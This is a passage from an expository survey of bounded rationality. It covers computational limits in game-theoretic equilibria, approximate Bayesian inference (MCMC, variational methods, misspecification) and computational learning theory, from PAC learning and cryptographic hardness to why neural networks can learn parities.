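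Where players do have to randomise, one may need much more memory than the other. *Randomness Requirements and Asymmetries in Nash Equilibria* (Orzech and Rinard, 2023) describes a game with eight moves per player and a single equilibrium, in which one player uses every move with probability 1/8 while the other needs probabilities such as 9/34 and 5/34. In larger games of this kind, the second player's denominator grows exponentially with the number of moves, while the first player's equals the number of moves.

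People rarely randomise perfectly, even when a lot of money is at stake. Mark Walker and John Wooders found that professional tennis players switch the side of their serve too often for their choices to be random. Halpern and Pass suggest that a server's choices need to look random only to a receiver who is also concentrating on the match. If finding the pattern takes more effort than it is worth to the receiver, both players can be in equilibrium.

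Penalizing memory use also gives a simple explanation of cooperation over a fixed number of rounds. In Halpern and Pass's version of the prisoner's dilemma, defecting in the last round gains 2 points, and a point in round $t$ is worth $\delta^t$, with $\delta$ between 0.5 and 1. If $\delta = 0.9$ and there are 100 rounds, the gain is worth $2 \times 0.9^{100}$, or about 0.00005. A memory penalty at least that large makes counting the rounds pointless, so tit for tat against itself is an equilibrium. Tit for tat incurs no penalty because the machine receives the other player's last move as an input and doesn't have to store it.

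The fate of tit for tat thus depends on exactly what a model limits:

| Limit on the players | Is tit for tat against itself an equilibrium? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| None, 100 rounds | No | Defecting in the last round pays |
| Cap of 2 to 99 states, 100 rounds | Yes | No permitted machine can count to the last round |
| Tiny price per state, endless game | No | Players drop the state that punishes |
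| Price on memory, free view of the last move, long discounted game | Yes | Counting costs more than it earns |

Halpern and Pass admit that a modeller can turn any computable set of strategies into an equilibrium by penalizing all the others heavily enough. They reply that people do keep using strategies they know aren't the best, because switching takes effort. That is true, but a modeller can't use it to work out how large the penalty should be. They give a better answer by proposing an experiment in which players are shown how many rounds remain. If players then behave differently, keeping count probably took them effort.

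Limits on computation also affect the design of auctions and other institutions. Designers often rely on the revelation principle, which says roughly that anything they can achieve in equilibrium, they can also achieve by asking people to report all their private information truthfully. Halpern and Pass give a counterexample. Two players each hold a number of, say, 1,000 bits. The numbers are either identical or agree in at most nine places, and the players win if they work out which is true while sending fewer than eleven bits each. They can do this by sending their first ten bits to a mediator, since two different numbers can't agree in all ten. They can't win by reporting their full numbers, because that would exceed the limit.

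### Are equilibria of repeated games easy to find?

The folk theorem gives repeated games many equilibria, and finding one is easy when there are two players. Michael Littman and Peter Stone published an algorithm for this case in 2005. But in *The Myth of the Folk Theorem* (2007), Borgs, Chayes and colleagues proved that finding even an approximate equilibrium of an endlessly repeated three-player game is as hard as finding one of a two-player game played once, which is PPAD-hard. They also concluded that no efficient learning method, including no-regret algorithms, is in general a best reply to itself in games with three or more players.

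A third player makes punishment harder. Suppose two players want to punish a third. All three choose heads or tails, and the third player wins a point unless both punishers choose the opposite side. If the punishers toss separate fair coins, the third player averages 0.75 points, and no other way of choosing separately does better. If they secretly share one coin toss and both play its result, the average falls to 0.5. The best coordinated punishment is easy to compute. But all the moves in a repeated game are public, so the punishers seem to have no way of agreeing on a secret.

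Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2013), in *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem*, solved this with cryptography. They accept the hardness proof but argue that people care about efficient algorithms partly because players have limited computing power, and the proof lets a player who breaks the agreement use unlimited power. In their model, every player is a polynomial-time machine that can remember earlier computations. The strategy has three stages:

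1. The players repeat an agreed sequence of moves.
2. If someone deviates, the others exchange a secret random number, using their moves in the game to send it under public-key encryption.
3. They feed the secret number into a function whose outputs look random, and use these outputs to coordinate their punishment forever.

The deviating player sees every message but can't decode it in polynomial time. A polynomial-time algorithm can find an approximate equilibrium for these players. Carrying out the threat may hurt the punishers, so the paper also gives a version with shorter punishments, in which punishing is in their interest. That version changes the encryption keys regularly because, whatever the key, some machine happens to contain it and could otherwise exploit it for too long.

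The two theorems are compatible because they make different assumptions about how players can deviate. Which one applies depends on whether the modelled agent could face an opponent able to break the encryption. The positive result also assumes that secure public-key encryption exists, which nobody has proved.

### How many steps people take

Modeling players as automata or Turing machines limits how they can carry out a strategy. Psychologists and economists have also measured in the laboratory how many steps of reasoning people use to predict one another.

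In the guessing game that Rosemarie Nagel published in 1995, each person in a group picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If the others choose at random, the average is about 50 and the best guess is about 33. If everyone works that out, the best guess is about 22. Repeating this reasoning lowers the best guess to about 15 and then further, and the only equilibrium is for everyone to choose 0. In Nagel's first round, guesses averaged about 37, with clusters near 33 and 22, and hardly anyone chose a number close to zero. When the target was half the average, the mean guess was about 27. Guesses fell towards zero as the groups repeated the game.

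With an average of 37, the winning number is about 25, so a player who stopped after two steps and guessed 22 would have done better than one who guessed 0. A guess of 22 therefore doesn't show that the player could reason no further, because they may have understood the whole argument and expected the others not to.

Larbi Alaoui and Antonio Penta (2016) proposed that people take another step of reasoning when they expect its benefit to outweigh the mental effort. They tested this with a game in which two players each ask for between 11 and 20 tokens and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for one less than the other gets a bonus of 20 tokens, and both get 10 extra if they ask for the same amount. Each step of reasoning lowers the request by one, from 20 towards the game's only equilibrium, 11. When the experimenters raised the bonus to 80, people asked for less, which is consistent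 with higher stakes making them reason further. They also asked for less when they believed their opponents were more sophisticated.

The change in the bonus allows another explanation. Asking for 17 gives up three certain tokens compared with asking for 20. Ignoring ties, a bonus of 20 makes this worthwhile if the probability that the other player asks for 18 is above 15%. A bonus of 80 lowers that threshold to 3.75%. Someone unsure about the opponent might therefore ask for less when the bonus is larger, without thinking any harder. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter would need to measure people's beliefs about their opponents as well as their choices.

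### What the ideal had hidden

Nash's theorem guarantees an equilibrium if players can mix their moves in any proportions, but it doesn't specify the source of the randomness. Backward induction relies on players always knowing which round they are in. If a model deducts utility for using these abilities, the equilibrium can vanish in rock-paper-scissors and cooperation can appear in the prisoner's dilemma. Most of these models still deduct nothing for searching for a strategy. Halpern and Pass suggest including this search by letting a player start with a few familiar machines and give up utility to think of more. They point out that it is then unclear what counts as an optimal decision, since the player may not yet have worked out the relevant probabilities and utilities.

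Being able to run more strategies never hurts a single agent with a fixed problem if it can choose among them at no cost, but it can hurt a player in a game. Two unlimited players score 100 points each over 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. If both are limited to machines with at most 50 states, they can score 300 each. If only one is limited, that player can use tit for tat while the other does the same until the last round and then defects, and they score 297 and 301. If the limited player openly acquired a bigger machine that could follow any strategy, both would go back to 100. The limit helps only because the other player knows about it, which also matters for programs that can read each other's code.

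## Approximating the posterior: Bayesian statistics

When game theorists limited their players, the set of equilibria changed. Bayesian statisticians, by contrast, still take the posterior defined by Bayes' rule as the right answer. They changed how they approximate it, mostly after 1990.

### When the posterior needed a formula

Suppose a coin with an unknown chance $\theta$ of heads lands heads 7 times in 10, and every value of $\theta$ was equally probable beforehand. The posterior is proportional to $\theta^7(1-\theta)^3$, and further tosses only add to the exponents. Statisticians call a prior conjugate when, as here, the posterior stays in the same family of curves. *Computing Bayes* (Martin, Frazier and Robert, 2022) describes such formulas as exceptions. Even with this formula, Thomas Bayes still had to calculate the probability that $\theta$ lies between two limits, and he found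 an exact solution only for cases with few heads or few tails.

*Bayesian Computing in the Undergraduate Statistics Curriculum* (2020) lists textbooks from the 1960s onwards that taught Bayesian statistics through conjugate priors or short lists of hypotheses. Evaluating the posterior on a grid is an alternative for one or two unknowns, but with ten grid values for each of 20 unknowns, it takes $10^{20}$ evaluations, or more than 3,000 years at a billion per second. Statisticians therefore had a strong reason to choose models whose posteriors they could write down, whether or not they believed the models.

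### Sampling without the denominator

An agent that can draw values at random from the posterior can estimate any probability by counting. If the draws are independent, the error shrinks with the square root of their number, however many unknowns there are. The difficulty is to make the draws without first computing the denominator in Bayes' rule. Nicholas Metropolis and four colleagues found a way in 1953, for a problem in physics. Applied to the coin, it works like this:

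1. Start anywhere, say at $\theta = 0.6$.
2. Propose a nearby value at random, with steps up and down equally likely. Say the proposal is 0.5.
3. Divide the posterior at the proposed value by the posterior at the current one. The denominator is the same in both and cancels, which leaves $0.5^{10}/(0.6^7 \times 0.4^3) \approx 0.545$.
4. If the ratio is at least 1, move. Otherwise move with a probability equal to the ratio, here 54.5%. If the move fails, stay and record the current value again.
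5. Repeat many times and use the recorded values as the sample.

A sequence in which each value depends only on the one before is a Markov chain, so the method is called Markov chain Monte Carlo, or MCMC. It works because, once the chain's values follow the posterior, moves between any two values are equally common in both directions, so further steps don't change the distribution. For example, the posterior at 0.5 is 54.5% as high as at 0.6, but the chain accepts every proposed move from 0.5 to 0.6 and only 54.5% of those from 0.6 to 0.5.

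Gibbs sampling, the version that Gelfand and Smith brought to statisticians in 1990, updates one unknown at a time while holding the others fixed. Martin and colleagues explain that this helps because the distribution of one unknown given the rest is often a standard one, even when the joint distribution is not. For example, suppose two unknowns are jointly normal, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and have a correlation of 0.9. The sampler draws $x_1$ from a normal distribution with mean $0.9x_2$ and variance $1 - 0.9^2 = 0.19$, then draws $x_2$ in the same way given the new $x_1$, and repeats these two steps.

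*A Short History of Markov Chain Monte Carlo* (2008) attributes part of the delay between 1953 and 1990 to a lack of computing power. *From EM to Data Augmentation* (2011) quotes Smith's 1991 remark that the Gibbs sampler needs substantial computation but doesn't require the analyst to have sophisticated numerical understanding. The method replaced some of the analyst's expertise with machine time, which was getting cheaper.

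### A guarantee about the limit

Under fairly mild conditions, the averages of an MCMC sample provably approach those of the posterior as the number of draws grows without limit, but a user can't tell from this result whether a particular run was long enough.

Successive draws resemble each other, which makes estimates less precise. In the Gibbs example, successive values of $x_1$ have a correlation of 0.81, so 10,000 draws estimate its mean about as precisely as 1,050 independent ones. If the correlation between the unknowns were 0.99, the 10,000 draws would be equivalent to only about 100. A user can see the correlation between draws in the recorded values and run the chain for longer.

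A chain that misses part of the posterior is harder to notice. Suppose the posterior has two equally large peaks, at −10 and 10, each with a standard deviation of 1. A chain that starts at −10 and takes steps of at most 1 can reach the other peak only by crossing a region around 0 where the density is less than $10^{-21}$ times its peak value. Its average will stay near −10, although the true mean is 0.

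The usual test, which Andrew Gelman and Donald Rubin proposed in 1992, is to start several chains far apart and compare them. Their statistic, $\hat R$, is roughly the square root of the ratio of the variance of all the draws together to the average variance within a chain. It should be close to 1. With one long chain stuck at each peak, it is about 14, which shows that the chains have failed. But if both chains happen to start near −10, it is close to 1 even though they have missed the other peak, so a good value shows only that the chains agree.

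### How many looks at the posterior a sample needs

Theorists measure the difficulty of sampling by the number of queries the sampler needs. Each query gives it the height of the log posterior at a point, up to a constant, and the slope there in every direction. Theorists know most about strongly log-concave distributions, whose log density curves downward everywhere and so has a single peak. The condition number $\kappa$ is the ratio of the log density's sharpest curvature to its gentlest. It is 100 for a normal distribution that is ten times as wide in its widest direction as in its narrowest.

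A simple chain picks a new direction at each step, so its moves partly cancel. To cross a distribution 100 steps wide, it needs about 10,000 steps, while a chain that kept its direction would need about 100. Yuan, Guo and Chen (2026), in *Reflected Proximal Dynamics for Accelerated High-Accuracy Log-Concave Sampling*, used this idea to sample with about $\sqrt{\kappa}\,d^{1/4}$ queries in $d$ dimensions, ignoring logarithmic factors. That figure assumes a warm start, meaning an initial draw from a distribution close to the target. Without one, their method takes about $\kappa^{6/7}d^{1/4}$ queries. *Accelerated High-Accuracy Sampling from a Warm Start* (2026) reached the same warm-start figure with a particle that travels in straight lines and changes direction at random times.

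A result in the *OpenAI Math Collection*, which appeared in autumn 2026, removed the fixed power of $d$. *Subpolynomial-Query Proximal Sampling Beyond Log-Concavity* (Guo, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) states that if the curvature lies between 1 and 2 and the sampler is given the peak's location, its samples can give every event a probability within 0.1 of the true value using at most $C_\nu d^\nu$ queries, for any $\nu > 0$, however small. The theorem limits the number of queries to the posterior but not the amount of computation between them.

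In November, *Towards the Query Complexity of Sampling under Strong Log-Concavity and Log-Sobolev Inequalities* (Zhou and Suzuki, 2026) proved that the number of queries can't fall to a power of $\log d$. Its hard distributions contain hidden random structure. Nearly all true samples pass a test based on that structure, while the outputs of a sampler that makes too few queries nearly always fail.

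| Task, at fixed accuracy and condition number | Queries needed as the dimension $d$ grows |
|---|---|
| Find the peak of a strongly log-concave distribution | A fixed number |
| Sample from a normal distribution | Proportional to $\log d$ |
| Sample from any strongly log-concave distribution | At least $e^{c(\log d)^{1/3}}$, but fewer than any fixed power of $d$ |
| Sample with no condition on the shape beyond smoothness and limited spread | Exponential in $d$ |

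An agent that needs only the most probable hypothesis can therefore use fewer queries than one that needs probabilities. The differences in the middle of the table matter less in practice. With $d$ at one million and the unknown constants set to 1, $d^{1/4}$ is about 32, $\log d$ is about 14, and the new lower bound is about 11, which is fewer queries than it takes to sample from a normal distribution.

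The shape of the posterior matters much more. Guo and colleagues extended OpenAI's method to distributions with several peaks, provided they satisfy a log-Sobolev inequality, which limits how hard it is for a random walk to get from one region to another. Zhou and Suzuki showed that under this condition the number of queries must grow in proportion to $\kappa$, so keeping a direction no longer reduces it to $\sqrt{\kappa}$. He and Zhang (2025) proved in *On the query complexity of sampling from non-log-concave distributions* that without such a condition, the number grows exponentially with the dimension.

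### Choosing from beliefs that are easy to store

Variational inference turns the problem into optimisation. The user picks a family of simple distributions, and the algorithm searches it for the member $q$ closest to the posterior $p$, usually by minimising

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \int q(x) \ln\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,dx$$

The denominator in Bayes' rule only adds a constant to this quantity, so the algorithm can ignore it. Variational inference is often much faster than MCMC on large problems. But MCMC would give the right answer if it ran for long enough, whereas a variational method can only get as close as its family of distributions allows.

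The most common family treats the unknowns as independent. Take again the two unknowns with variance 1 and correlation 0.9, and approximate them by independent normal distributions with variances $s_1$ and $s_2$. Apart from a constant,

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \frac{s_1 + s_2}{2 \times 0.19} - \frac{1}{2}\ln s_1 - \frac{1}{2}\ln s_2$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $s_1$ to zero gives $s_1 = 0.19$, and $s_2$ is the same. The algorithm gets both means right, but its variances are less than a fifth of the true ones. Its 95% interval contains only about 61% of the posterior. The variances are too small because the KL formula heavily penalises $q$ for putting probability where $p$ has almost none, so the best independent approximation shrinks to fit inside the long, narrow posterior. Although both unknowns are uncertain here, 0.19 is the variance of one when the other is known exactly.

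Enlarging every reported variance wouldn't fix the problem. Suppose the unknowns are next year's profits at two branches of a shop. The true variance is 3.8 for their total and 0.2 for the difference between them, but the approximation gives 0.38 for both. An owner who relied on it would be far too confident about the total and not confident enough about which branch will do better. Before using a variational approximation, a designer should work out which combinations of unknowns the decision depends on.

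### Reporting unfinished work as uncertainty

Some methods report more uncertainty when they stop early. The main examples use Gaussian processes, which model the values of an unknown function as jointly normal. With $n$ data points, computing the exact posterior requires solving $n$ linear equations, which takes time proportional to $n^3$ by the standard method. Programs often stop early or simplify the equations, then report the result as if it were exact.

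In *Posterior and Computational Uncertainty in Gaussian Processes* (2022), Jonathan Wenger and colleagues treat each step of the solver as learning one weighted combination of the data. Whatever the solver has not yet used remains uncertain. The variance they report is the sum of two parts:

$$\text{reported variance} = \text{variance from limited data} + \text{variance from unfinished computation}$$

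For example, suppose an unknown quantity has a prior variance of 1, and two measurements of it have independent errors, each with variance 1. The exact posterior variance is 1/3. A solver that stops after using one measurement reports 1/2, of which 1/6 comes from unfinished computation. The solver can calculate the 1/2 without calculating the 1/3. If its first step had used the sum of the two measurements instead, it would have reached 1/3 in that step, so the variance it reports depends on which steps it takes as well as how many.

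The 2022 method still takes time proportional to $n^2$. In 2024, *Computation-Aware Gaussian Processes* by Wenger and colleagues introduced a version that takes time proportional to $n$ and can also be used to choose the model's settings. They trained it on 1.8 million data points in a few hours on a single graphics processor. The added variance accounts for limited computation but not for the chance that the Gaussian process describes the world badly.

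### When the truth is not on the list

Suppose an agent assumes that a coin lands heads either 20% or 80% of the time and gives the two values equal prior probability, but the coin is actually fair. After 55 heads in 100 tosses, the posterior odds are $4^{10}$, or about a million, to one in favour of 80%, and after 45 heads they favour 20% by the same amount. A fair coin gives a result at least this far from 50 heads in about 37% of sets of 100 tosses. As the tosses continue, the agent will keep switching between the two values and will usually be almost certain of the one it currently favours.

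Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, found a less obvious failure in ordinary regression. For each data point, they tossed a fair coin. On heads, they drew $x$ uniformly between −1 and 1 and set $y$ to noise centred on zero. On tails, they put the point exactly at (0, 0). The best prediction is always $y = 0$. The Bayesian model included polynomials of degree 0 to 50, and this flat line had substantial prior probability. The model's error was to assume that the noise was equally large at every point.

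With 100 points, the posterior favoured complicated curves that predicted badly. In versions with no upper limit on complexity, it moved to more and more complex models as the data grew. The learner did very well when Grünwald and van Ommen trained it without the points at (0, 0), even though those points lie on the correct line.

Bayes' rule favors hypotheses that give the data high probability, and the learner did well by this measure even though it predicted $y$ badly. By averaging many wiggly curves that all pass near the origin, it could be very confident at $x = 0$, where half the data lay. This raised the probability it gave the data by more than its bad predictions elsewhere lowered it. Its averaged forecast even gave the data a higher probability than the best single hypothesis did, by a margin that would have probability below $e^{-30}$ if the model were right.

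Their remedy is to give the data less weight, using a learning rate $\eta$:

$$p_\eta(\theta \mid x) \propto p(\theta)\, p(x \mid \theta)^\eta$$

Ordinary updating has $\eta = 1$, and at $\eta = 0$ the agent never learns. Grünwald and van Ommen's SafeBayes algorithm tries several learning rates and scores each by how well hypotheses drawn at random from its posterior predict the next data point. Because it scores single hypotheses, it doesn't reward the averaging that misled the learner. In the polynomial example it chose about 0.4, so 100 points counted as 40, and the predictions became good. Bayesian methods for choosing $\eta$ did not reduce it nearly enough. Grünwald and van Ommen say that someone who only wants to give future data high probability should keep ordinary Bayes. They also say it is still unclear how often real data cause this failure.

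Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013), in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, went further and replaced the likelihood with any loss $\ell$ that measures how badly $\theta$ fits an observation:

$$p(\theta \mid x) \propto p(\theta)\, \exp\Big(-w \sum_i \ell(\theta, x_i)\Big)$$

With the negative log likelihood as the loss and $w = 1$, this is Bayes' rule. With the absolute error as the loss, an agent can learn about a median without describing the noise, but the weight $w$ then has no natural value. For example, converting the loss from euros to cents makes the data count a hundred times as much unless $w$ changes too.

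Researchers disagree about what the result means. *Principles of Bayesian Inference using General Divergence Criteria* (2018) holds that anyone who updates this way must be prepared to bet at the resulting odds. *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?* (2026) argues that the method selects randomised decision rules, and amounts to updating beliefs only when the loss is logarithmic. The coin example suggests caution about betting. With $\eta = 0.1$ and 55 heads, the odds for 80% fall from 1,000,000:1 to 4:1, but the agent still gives the next toss a 68% chance of heads.

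There is also no agreed way to set the learning rate. *Learning rate selection via weighted Fisher divergence* (2026) cites a comparison by Wu and Martin in which no method consistently dealt with severe misspecification. *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian inference* (2025) notes that with enough data the predictions may hardly depend on the rate, so predictive accuracy can't always determine which rate to use.

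An orthodox Bayesian would reply that the model is wrong and needs enlarging. If the agent adds a fair coin to its list with the same prior probability as the others, 55 heads in 100 favour it over the 80% coin by about 4.8 million to one. In the regression, the statistician could let the size of the noise depend on $x$. Enlarging the model is the better remedy when one knows what is missing, because it corrects the beliefs instead of weakening them, but a statistician with real data often doesn't know. Every addition also adds unknowns to the computation, so a bounded agent can run out of resources before its list includes the truth.

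### What the ideal had hidden

The prior and the evidence determine an ideal agent's posterior. Two agents that approximate it can start with the same prior and see the same data but report different beliefs. In the example with a correlation of 0.9, an agent that uses a long Gibbs run reports a variance close to 1, while one that uses an approximation treating the variables as independent reports 0.19. Interpreting a bounded agent's probabilities therefore requires knowing which algorithm produced them and when it stopped.

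Bayes' rule also compares only the hypotheses on the list. Their probabilities add up to 1 however badly they all fit, so the coin agent can't detect a poor fit from its posterior odds of a million to one. It can detect one by comparing the number of heads with what its favored hypothesis predicts. If the coin landed heads 80% of the time, 100 tosses would give about 80 heads with a standard deviation of 4, and the observed 55 is more than six standard deviations below that.

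Statisticians make the same kind of check in complicated models by simulating data from the fitted model and comparing them with the real data. *Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent* (2025) did this for three regression tasks, with seven learning rates between 1/8 and 8. At every rate, the test rejected the wrong models and did not reject the correct ones. Bayes' rule doesn't specify which feature of the data to compare or how large a mismatch to tolerate, so the user has to decide. It also doesn't supply a new hypothesis if the model fails, so somebody has to think of one.

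## Requiring learning to be fast: learning theory

Statisticians judge an approximate posterior by how close it comes to the one Bayes' rule defines. Leslie Valiant's *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984) instead made a time limit part of the definition of success. A learner succeeds only if it finds a good rule in polynomial time, so an exponential-time method fails even if it finds a better rule.

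### Valiant's definition

An unknown distribution $D$ produces examples, and an unknown rule $f$ from a known class gives each one a yes-or-no label. The learner sees $m$ labelled examples and returns a hypothesis $h$. Whatever the rule and the distribution, it must satisfy

$$\Pr\Big[\Pr_{x \sim D}[h(x) \neq f(x)] \le \varepsilon\Big] \ge 1 - \delta$$

Such a learner is "probably approximately correct", or PAC. "Approximately" allows for rare cases missing from the examples, and "probably" allows for the chance that the examples are unrepresentative. The learner's running time must be polynomial in the size of an example, $1/\varepsilon$ and $1/\delta$. The hypothesis must also be quick to use. Otherwise the learner could return the raw data and leave the search for a rule until someone wants a prediction, so the time limit would not cover the search.

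Statistical theory asks only how large $m$ has to be. Suppose the learner picks, from a finite set $\mathcal{H}$, any rule that fits all the examples. A rule with error above $\varepsilon$ fits $m$ independent examples with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^m \le e^{-\varepsilon m}$. The chance that any such rule fits is therefore at most $|\mathcal{H}|e^{-\varepsilon m}$, which falls to $\delta$ when

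$$m = \frac{\ln|\mathcal{H}| + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

Because of the logarithm, squaring the number of rules at most doubles the number of examples. For infinite classes, the VC dimension takes the place of $\ln|\mathcal{H}|$. It is the largest number of examples that rules in the class can label in every possible way. Servedio (2025) points out in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* that a polynomial number of examples is enough to learn even an arbitrary polynomial-size circuit, if the learner may take exponential time.

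### Buying computation with data

Suppose a doctor diagnoses a disease from 20 yes-or-no symptoms, using a rule with three terms, such as "fever and a rash, or a cough and no fever, or swollen glands and fatigue". Each term can require a symptom, forbid it or ignore it, so there are $3^{20}$ possible terms and at most $3^{60}$ rules. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the bound is

$$m = \frac{60 \ln 3 + \ln 100}{0.05} \approx 1{,}410$$

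About 1,400 patients are therefore enough, but finding a three-term rule that fits them is hard. In *Computational Limitations on Learning from Examples* (1988), Leonard Pitt and Valiant proved that learning such rules is NP-hard when the learner's answer must also be a three-term rule. A polynomial-time learner that could always do this would give every problem in NP a fast randomised algorithm.

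The reduction, as Servedio explains it, starts from the NP-hard problem of colouring the points of a network with three colours so that linked points always differ. Each point $i$ becomes a sick patient who has every symptom except $i$. Each link between $i$ and $j$ becomes a healthy patient who has every symptom except $i$ and $j$. Given a colouring, the red term requires every symptom whose point isn't red, and the other two terms follow the same pattern. The red term accepts the patients for red points and rejects every healthy patient, because at least one end of each link isn't red. Conversely, given a three-term rule that fits all the patients, one can colour each point by a term that accepts its patient. Linked points can't get the same colour, because a term that accepted both their patients would also accept the healthy patient who lacks both symptoms.

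Learning theorists call a learner proper if its answer must have the same form as the rules in the original class. Without this requirement, the problem becomes easy. "Fever and a rash, or a cough and fatigue" means the same as "(fever or cough) and (fever or fatigue) and (rash or cough) and (rash or fatigue)". In the same way, any three-term rule can be rewritten as a list of clauses that must all hold, each with at most three parts joined by "or". The learner starts with every possible clause and crosses out any that a sick patient violates. No sick patient violates a clause of the true rule, so those clauses survive, and the remaining list fits all the data.

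Each symptom can be present or absent, so there are 40 conditions and at most $40^3 = 64{,}000$ clauses. The learner's hypothesis can be any subset of these clauses.

| Form of the answer | Possible hypotheses | Examples that suffice | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three terms | $3^{60}$ | About 1,400 | NP-hard in general |
| List of clauses, by the simple count | $2^{64{,}000}$ | About 887,000 | Fast |
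| List of clauses, without repeats | $2^{9{,}920}$ | About 138,000 | Fast |

Even with 887,000 patients, a machine that checks a billion clauses a second finishes in about a minute. Using more data has reduced the computation needed. The simple count overstates how many patients are needed, because it treats the same clause written in a different order as a new one. Without the repeats, the bound is still about a hundred times larger than the bound for three terms.

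These bounds give a sufficient number of examples, so they don't prove that a fast learner needs more than a slow one. Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness*, constructed a class of rules for which it does. Each rule contains the solution to a logical formula, written in an error-correcting code, and each useful example shows the formula and one bit of the encoded solution. A learner with a number of examples proportional to the formula's size $n$ can decode the solution, but one with only a few has to solve the formula itself. Unless NP has fast randomised algorithms, a learner with only about $\log n$ examples can't be fast, whatever form its answer takes. A sharper version of this result assumed a randomised form of ETH and lost its support in October 2026.

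### Rules that no fast learner can find

In *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata*, Michael Kearns and Valiant noted that a class may be hard to learn when the learner must state its hypothesis in one form, but easy when it can use another. They used public-key encryption to find classes that are hard to learn whatever form the hypothesis takes.

One such system turns a message $x$ into the remainder after dividing $x^3$ by $N$, where $N$ is the product of two secret primes. With $N = 55$, the message 7 becomes 13, because $7^3 = 343 = 6 \times 55 + 13$. Someone who knows the factors 5 and 11 can work out that raising 13 to the power 27 and taking the remainder gives back 7. An eavesdropper who knows only $N$ can't easily decrypt messages when $N$ is large, but can encrypt as many as they like. Each message they encrypt gives them an example of correct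 decryption, such as "13 gives 7" or "8 gives 2". A program that learned to decrypt from these examples would break the system.

For a 2,000-bit $N$ there are fewer than $2^{2000}$ decryption rules. By the sample bound, an ideal learner therefore needs at most about 28,000 examples to learn any one bit of the message with 95% accuracy. But if the encryption is secure, a polynomial-time learner fails however many examples it has.

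Kearns and Valiant then simplified the rule by adding the remainders of $y^2$, $y^4$, $y^8$ and so on to each encrypted message $y$. The learner could have calculated these itself, so the rule is no easier to learn. But decryption now only requires multiplying some of the given numbers together, which a fairly small logical formula can do. Polynomial-size formulas are therefore hard to learn too. These results need a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, because the encryption must be hard to break for typical keys, not just for the hardest ones.

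### Learning with too little memory

A few limits on learning can be proved without assuming any conjecture. In parity learning, each example is a string of $n$ bits, and its label is 1 if an odd number of the bits in a hidden subset are ones, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the examples 100, 110 and 011 have labels 1, 1 and 0. The first example shows that the first bit is in the subset. The second then rules out the second bit, and the third rules out the third bit. For any $n$, a learner can find the hidden subset by solving linear equations, and slightly more than $n$ random examples are almost always enough.

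But to solve the equations, the learner has to store about $n$ of them, at $n$ bits each. *Fast Learning Requires Good Memory* (Raz, 2016) proved that any learner with less than $n^2/25$ bits of memory needs exponentially many examples. For $n = 1{,}000$, solving the equations takes about a million bits, or 125 kilobytes, and Raz's threshold is 5 kilobytes. A learner could instead hold one candidate subset at a time and test it on new examples, which takes little memory, but it may have to test $2^{1000}$ candidates.

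Raz's learner sees each example once. Reading the data again doesn't help much, since *Tight Time-Space Lower Bounds for Constant-Pass Learning* (2023) proved that a learner allowed any fixed number of passes still needs either memory proportional to $n^2$ or exponentially many examples. *Exponential memory/query-complexity tradeoffs in high-accuracy feasibility problems* (2026) lists similar trade-offs for more practical problems, including linear regression and principal component analysis, and the *OpenAI Math Collection* includes one for regression without noise. Someone bounding a learner should therefore set its memory and data supply together, because a small cut in memory can make the data requirement impossible to meet.

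### Why neural networks learn anyway

Parities are also hard for neural networks. Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes a network's weights in whichever direction lowers its average error. If every input is equally likely, two different parities agree exactly half the time. A guess that gets all but one of the hidden bits right therefore predicts no better than a coin toss, so the average error doesn't show that the guess is close. Kearns proved that no efficient learner can find parities from such averages alone. *A Distribution-Free Separation Between Learned and Fixed Features* (2026) notes that specially built networks can learn parities by imitating the equation-solving method, but researchers strongly believe that networks used in practice can't.

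Yet networks learn many practical tasks well. One proposed reason is that real-world rules are built from small parts. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory of deep learning, restates a theorem that every efficiently computable function is a combination of functions with only a few inputs each. This includes parities, so the property can't separate easy rules from hard ones. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) adds that being able to represent such functions doesn't guarantee learning them. It mentions "staircase" functions as a better candidate, such as $x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3$, where each $x_i$ is 1 or −1 and finding the first term helps a learner find the next.

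*Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model can be hard to train even when it has essentially no bad local minima. These are settings that no small change improves although much better ones exist elsewhere, and many researchers think training works because networks have none. Furman and colleagues proved that tree tensor networks, a simplified model that can express parities, have essentially no bad local minima if their weights are as small as possible. They can still be hard to train because of extremely flat regions. For a parity of 60 bits, the error near a half-learned solution changes roughly with the 30th power of the distance moved, so a step of 0.1 changes it by about $10^{-30}$.

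Training data can also contain hints that the hardness proofs exclude. *Positive Distribution Shift as a Framework for Understanding Tractable Learning* (Medvedev, Attias and colleagues, 2026) argues that training on a different distribution from the one the learner will face can make learning easier. Suppose the label is the parity of three hidden bits out of 1,000. If ones and zeros are equally common, no single bit is related to the label. If only 10% of the bits in the training data are ones, the label is 1 in 82% of examples where a given hidden bit is 1 and in 18% of those where it is 0. The other 997 bits are still unrelated to the label. The learner can therefore find the hidden bits one at a time, and the rule it finds is also correct when ones and zeros are equally common.

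Worked steps can serve the same purpose. In *Learning through Internalization*, Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026) trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, on examples that included intermediate results. They then removed these results a few at a time until the network gave the answer directly. They proved that a simplified transformer trained this way learns parities. In experiments on related tasks, removing more steps made answers faster but less accurate on inputs unlike the training examples.

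This does not contradict the hardness proofs, because the learner receives different data, but it also does not explain why ordinary data so often contain enough hints. Before applying a worst-case result to a particular learner, a designer should check whether its training data will show partial progress.

### Keeping up with the best of a fixed set

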